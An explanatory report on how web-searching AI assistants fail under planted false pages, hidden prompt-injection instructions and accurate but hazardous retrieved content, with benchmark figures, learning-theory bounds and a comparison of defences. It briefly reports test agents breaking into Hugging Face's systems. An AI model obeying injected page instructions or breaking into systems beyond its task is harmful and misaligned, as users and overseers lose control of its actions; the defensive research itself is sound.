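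Measuring the error rate on searches alone doesn't solve the problem, because the adversary can act after the measurement. The binomial bound on selective risk fails for the same reason. The adversary also chooses the direction of the error. If calling a dangerous pair safe has a loss of 1 and the opposite mistake has a loss of 0.2, random errors that go either way equally often have an average loss of 0.6, but the adversary can make every error the kind with a loss of 1.

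### Planted falsehoods

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily search agents accept a bad page. Each of its 300 tests used an ordinary question and added one generated page to five genuine search results. The page contained false information, hidden instructions, advertising, biased material or harmful advice. An agent failed if its final answer had the bad effect the page was designed to produce.

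GPT-4.1-mini failed 90.5% of the tests when the system gave it the search results for the user's own question. It failed 77.8% when it could decide what to search for, and 57.4% in a research system that searches repeatedly. The average failure rate over all 17 models was 63.1% when they were given the results and 49.3% when they chose their own searches. On average, pages with false information caused failures most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, failing 4.6% of the tests when it chose its own searches. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

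These are failure rates once a bad page has arrived, so they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues also kept only tests that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had failed. But the rates help to estimate $\eta$, the chance of meeting a planted page multiplied by the chance of acting on it. If one search in 100 returns such a page and the damage is 5, a failure rate of 4.6% adds about 0.002 to the cost of a search, while a rate of 90.5% adds about 0.045. For the pair at 0.85, only the model with the lower failure rate should search.

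Low-quality pages are common even when nobody is targeting an agent. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked search results came from content farms or similar sites. They also asked an agent 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search, and 46 answers changed. Many of these changes made the agent more accepting of risky or unproven treatments, though some answers might also have changed on a second run without search.

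Users may not notice anything wrong. When the agents chose their own searches, a model rated the apparent helpfulness of their answers at 91.4 out of 100 without the planted page and 92.2 with it.

The effect of a false page also depends on how much the model is allowed to rely on its own knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small, compressed Llama model with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and gives them to the model with the question. The prompt told the model to answer only from three retrieved passages or reply that it did not have enough information. A program then changed names or numbers in some of the passages, or inserted the word "not".

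| Altered passages | Right answers lost | Repeated an altered detail | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column of results covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the original passages, and the other two cover all runs. Many of the lost answers became abstentions, which carry a much smaller penalty than errors in the drug example. But the model can abstain without detecting the change. Of the replies that repeated an altered detail, 57.6% also included a statement that the model lacked information.

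The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 37 different questions. The 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rows also contain different mixes of questions, because the program could only alter passages that contained something suitable.

In control runs with no passages and a prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. With the original passages, it answered 77.6% correctly. With three true passages about unrelated subjects, it abstained in all 147 runs. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers with no passages, but replied that it lacked information when the retrieved passages didn't help.

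The instruction to use only the passages had kept the model from using its memory. In the drug example, this would discard a confidence of 0.85 and make the patient's answer depend entirely on the page, with nothing to counter a false one. Letting memory override the page prevents some errors but also blocks corrections, as Setiawan's checks showed. The questions here were about famous people and places, so ignoring memory would do less harm on subjects where the model's memory is less reliable.

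### Instructions hidden in pages

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the text of any web pages as one sequence of tokens. If a page contains a command, the model may follow it as though the user had given it. Developers call this indirect prompt injection. The classical theory has no equivalent, because the oracle's reply is a label such as "safe" or "dangerous", which cannot contain a command.

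Developers' own figures have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (July 2026), Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with its protective software on. Without this software, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. The later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 became more robust to such attacks, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

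The number of attempts matters because an attacker who fails can usually try again. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and real attackers look for whatever the tests missed. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that a researcher had made Anthropic's programming agent run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed. The 80% and the 0% come from different products and tests, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer who relied on the lower figure would underestimate what a tailored attack can do.

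A model that resists instructions hidden in web pages can still be misled by falsehoods. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 never followed a hidden instruction when it chose its own searches, but other kinds of bad page still misled it. A model that learns to ignore commands in web pages still has to consider their factual claims, because it searched for those.

### Accurate pages that do harm

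The third danger is that a correct answer can be harmful. This requires no attacker, though in some cases the user is one. The classical loss assigns zero loss to every correct answer, but when someone asks how to make a weapon, the correct answer is the worst outcome, so an accurate oracle does more damage than an unreliable one.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight gave markedly more unsafe answers with them. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust.

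Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after it had read a safe set. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning an explanation of how to counter climate denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own knowledge that it would have withheld if given only the question. An and colleagues suspect that summarising documents differs too much from the situations covered by the models' safety training.

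A later benchmark, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separates the possible causes by giving five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often each model supplied the harmful information correctly.

| Model | No pages | With a page containing the answer | With pages on the topic only | With unrelated pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
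| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A page containing the answer raised the rate sharply for every model. All the pages came from Wikipedia, so using a reputable source does not prevent this. But a user could have found the same pages without the model, so the model adds harm mostly by making them easier to find, understand and use.

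Pages that were on the topic but lacked the answer had much less effect. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automatic judges rate whether the replies were unsafe. By their ratings, such pages made Qwen clearly less safe and Phi slightly less safe, while the other three models' rates of unsafe replies stayed near or below their usual levels. This supports the finding about harmless documents for only one model in five. The two studies used different models, questions and judges, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

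Unrelated pages made all five models safer, so the length of the added text alone can't be the cause. But part of the improvement came from replies saying that the documents lacked the information, which this report counts as abstentions rather than refusals. Fasolino's control runs produced similar abstentions. A model that abstains for this reason looks safe only until a search finds a page with the information. An and colleagues give a similar warning about Gemma-7B, which seemed safe with retrieval but also declined to answer 22.2% of harmless questions.

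### Theory for chosen inputs

Theorists have studied two related problems, in which an adversary chooses some of the questions or tampers with the decision to defer.

For the first, take the drug that is safe up to an unknown dose. The learner knows that 20 mg is safe and 50 mg is harmful. An adversary always asks about a dose between the highest known to be safe and the lowest known to be harmful. Both "safe" and "harmful" could be wrong, so a learner that has to answer may err every time, even though it always hears the true answer afterwards.

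A learner that abstains inside this gap never errs, and the adversary's questions can only narrow the gap. Suppose other questions come from ordinary patients, whose doses follow one fixed distribution. The $t$-th ordinary dose falls inside the gap only if it is closer to the limit than every earlier ordinary dose on the same side, which has probability at most $2/t$. Over a million ordinary questions, the learner therefore abstains fewer than 29 times on average, however many questions the adversary adds.

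*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) turns this situation into a general model. The model counts mistakes on all questions but abstentions only on ordinary ones, because otherwise an adversary could increase the learner's loss by asking thousands of hard questions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some of the original proofs and extends the theory to randomly mislabelled examples, though only for problems with a single limit like this one.

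The newest bounds are in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026). Let $d$ be the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for the dose limit. If the learner knows how ordinary questions are distributed, then over $T$ questions and for any $\beta>0$ it can achieve

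$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected abstentions on ordinary questions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

With $d=10$ and $\beta=T=1{,}000{,}000$, this allows about 480 mistakes and two abstentions. If the learner doesn't know the distribution and the adversary must choose all the extra questions in advance, both numbers can grow like $\sqrt{dT}$, which is about 3,200 in the same example, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, in general, no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

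The web is closer to the case of an adversary who reacts to the learner, where the guarantee is much weaker. For linear classifiers with $p$ features and $T$ questions, the bound on mistakes includes a term that grows like $p^5(\ln T)^5$. With ten features and a million questions, that term is about 50 billion, far more than the number of questions, so the bound guarantees nothing at this scale.

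All these results assume that one hypothesis in a known set is always right and that the learner receives true labels, though in some versions only when it answers. They also assume that abstaining on an adversary's question carries no penalty. The theory therefore protects an assistant from someone who chooses awkward questions, but not from someone who plants a page with a false answer to an honest question. Heinzler's treatment of noisy labels doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the errors are random rather than chosen by an adversary.

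The second problem is an attack on the selector. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, consider small changes to an input that make a system send it to the wrong expert. An attacker might want to cause errors, or to send more work to a partner who charges for each case. Their method trains the selector on the worst input within a distance $\gamma$ of the real one. If $\ell(r(x'),j)$ is 1 when the selector $r$ fails to choose expert $j$ for input $x'$, and 0 otherwise, the quantity to keep small is

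$$\sup_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\gamma}\ell(r(x'),j),$$

weighted by how much worse the other experts would be. Montreuil and colleagues give guarantees that minimising a smooth version of this loss leads to the best robust choice of expert.

The method treats the experts as fixed and leaves their defences to whoever trains them. For an assistant that searches, it could make the decision to search harder to manipulate through small changes in the question. It would not protect the assistant from a false page returned after a sensible decision to search.

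### Comparing the defences

Without a theory of lying sources, developers rely on practical measures, and each of them works against only some of the dangers.

| Defence | Planted falsehoods | Hidden instructions | Hazardous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sources | Removes some | Removes some | Misses reputable pages |
| Requiring sources to agree | Works unless someone plants several pages | Little help, since one page can be enough | No help, since accurate pages agree |
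| Separating data from instructions | No help | The most direct defence | No help |
| Read-only access | Does not prevent wrong answers | Limits the damage | No help |

Hazardous content needs other measures, such as checking the question and the finished answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also recommend testing a model's safety with retrieval on, because results from tests without retrieval don't carry over.

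Dong and colleagues tested two defences against bad pages. Warning the agent in its prompt about unreliable websites barely helped. When GPT-4.1-mini checked each page before the agent used it, it caught 44.2% of the planted ones and roughly halved the failure rate. The same model often accepted such pages when it was answering the question, so a separate check draws on an ability it otherwise doesn't use. Most of the pages it caught were poorly disguised, and a careful attacker's pages would probably get through more often.

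In the drug example, catching 44.2% of planted pages lowers their expected damage from 0.05 to about 0.028. Searching then costs 0.168, still more than answering the pair at 0.85. The filter would have to catch more than 80% of planted pages to change the decision. Restricting searches to a list of approved medical databases might achieve that, but the assistant would lose access to anything they don't cover.

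Checking whether sources agree works very well against random errors. If three independent pages are each false 1% of the time, at least two are false only 0.03% of the time. But someone who can plant one false page can often plant three, so the chance of a false majority may still be 1%.

In experiments, extra genuine sources diluted the effect of a single bad one. When Dong and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini choose up to three searches, it failed 74.6% of the tests. Requiring all three lowered the rate to 49.9%, and requiring nine lowered it to 36.7%. The setup favoured this defence, because the planted page appeared only in the first search and all the later results were genuine. In the drug example, a second search also costs 0.10 to avoid an expected loss of at most 0.05. Reading more results from the same search would cost less.

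A system separates data from instructions by marking or scanning a page's text so that the model treats it only as material to read. Anthropic's protective software for Opus 5 scans incoming text for hidden instructions and, as a second layer, blocks dangerous actions before they take effect. According to The Decoder, an attacker has to get past both. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would succeed, but an attacker who can study both layers may find a way to defeat them together.

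Read-only access limits the damage from an attack but doesn't make one less likely. If the assistant can't send messages, change files or run programs, the worst a planted page can cause is a wrong answer, with a loss of 1 instead of 5. A 1% chance of that adds 0.01, so the search costs 0.15, the same as answering the pair at 0.85. But live web access is never quite read-only, because every query or page request sends information out. Searching a stored copy of the web avoids this.

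OpenAI now uses such a copy in training, to contain its models rather than to shield them from false pages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company trains its frontier models with no live internet access. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI now trains the models in an "offline world" of indexed and cached pages. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reported that Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models.

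A stored copy excludes pages planted after its date but keeps any planted earlier. OpenAI's released agents, such as Dots, still browse the live web.
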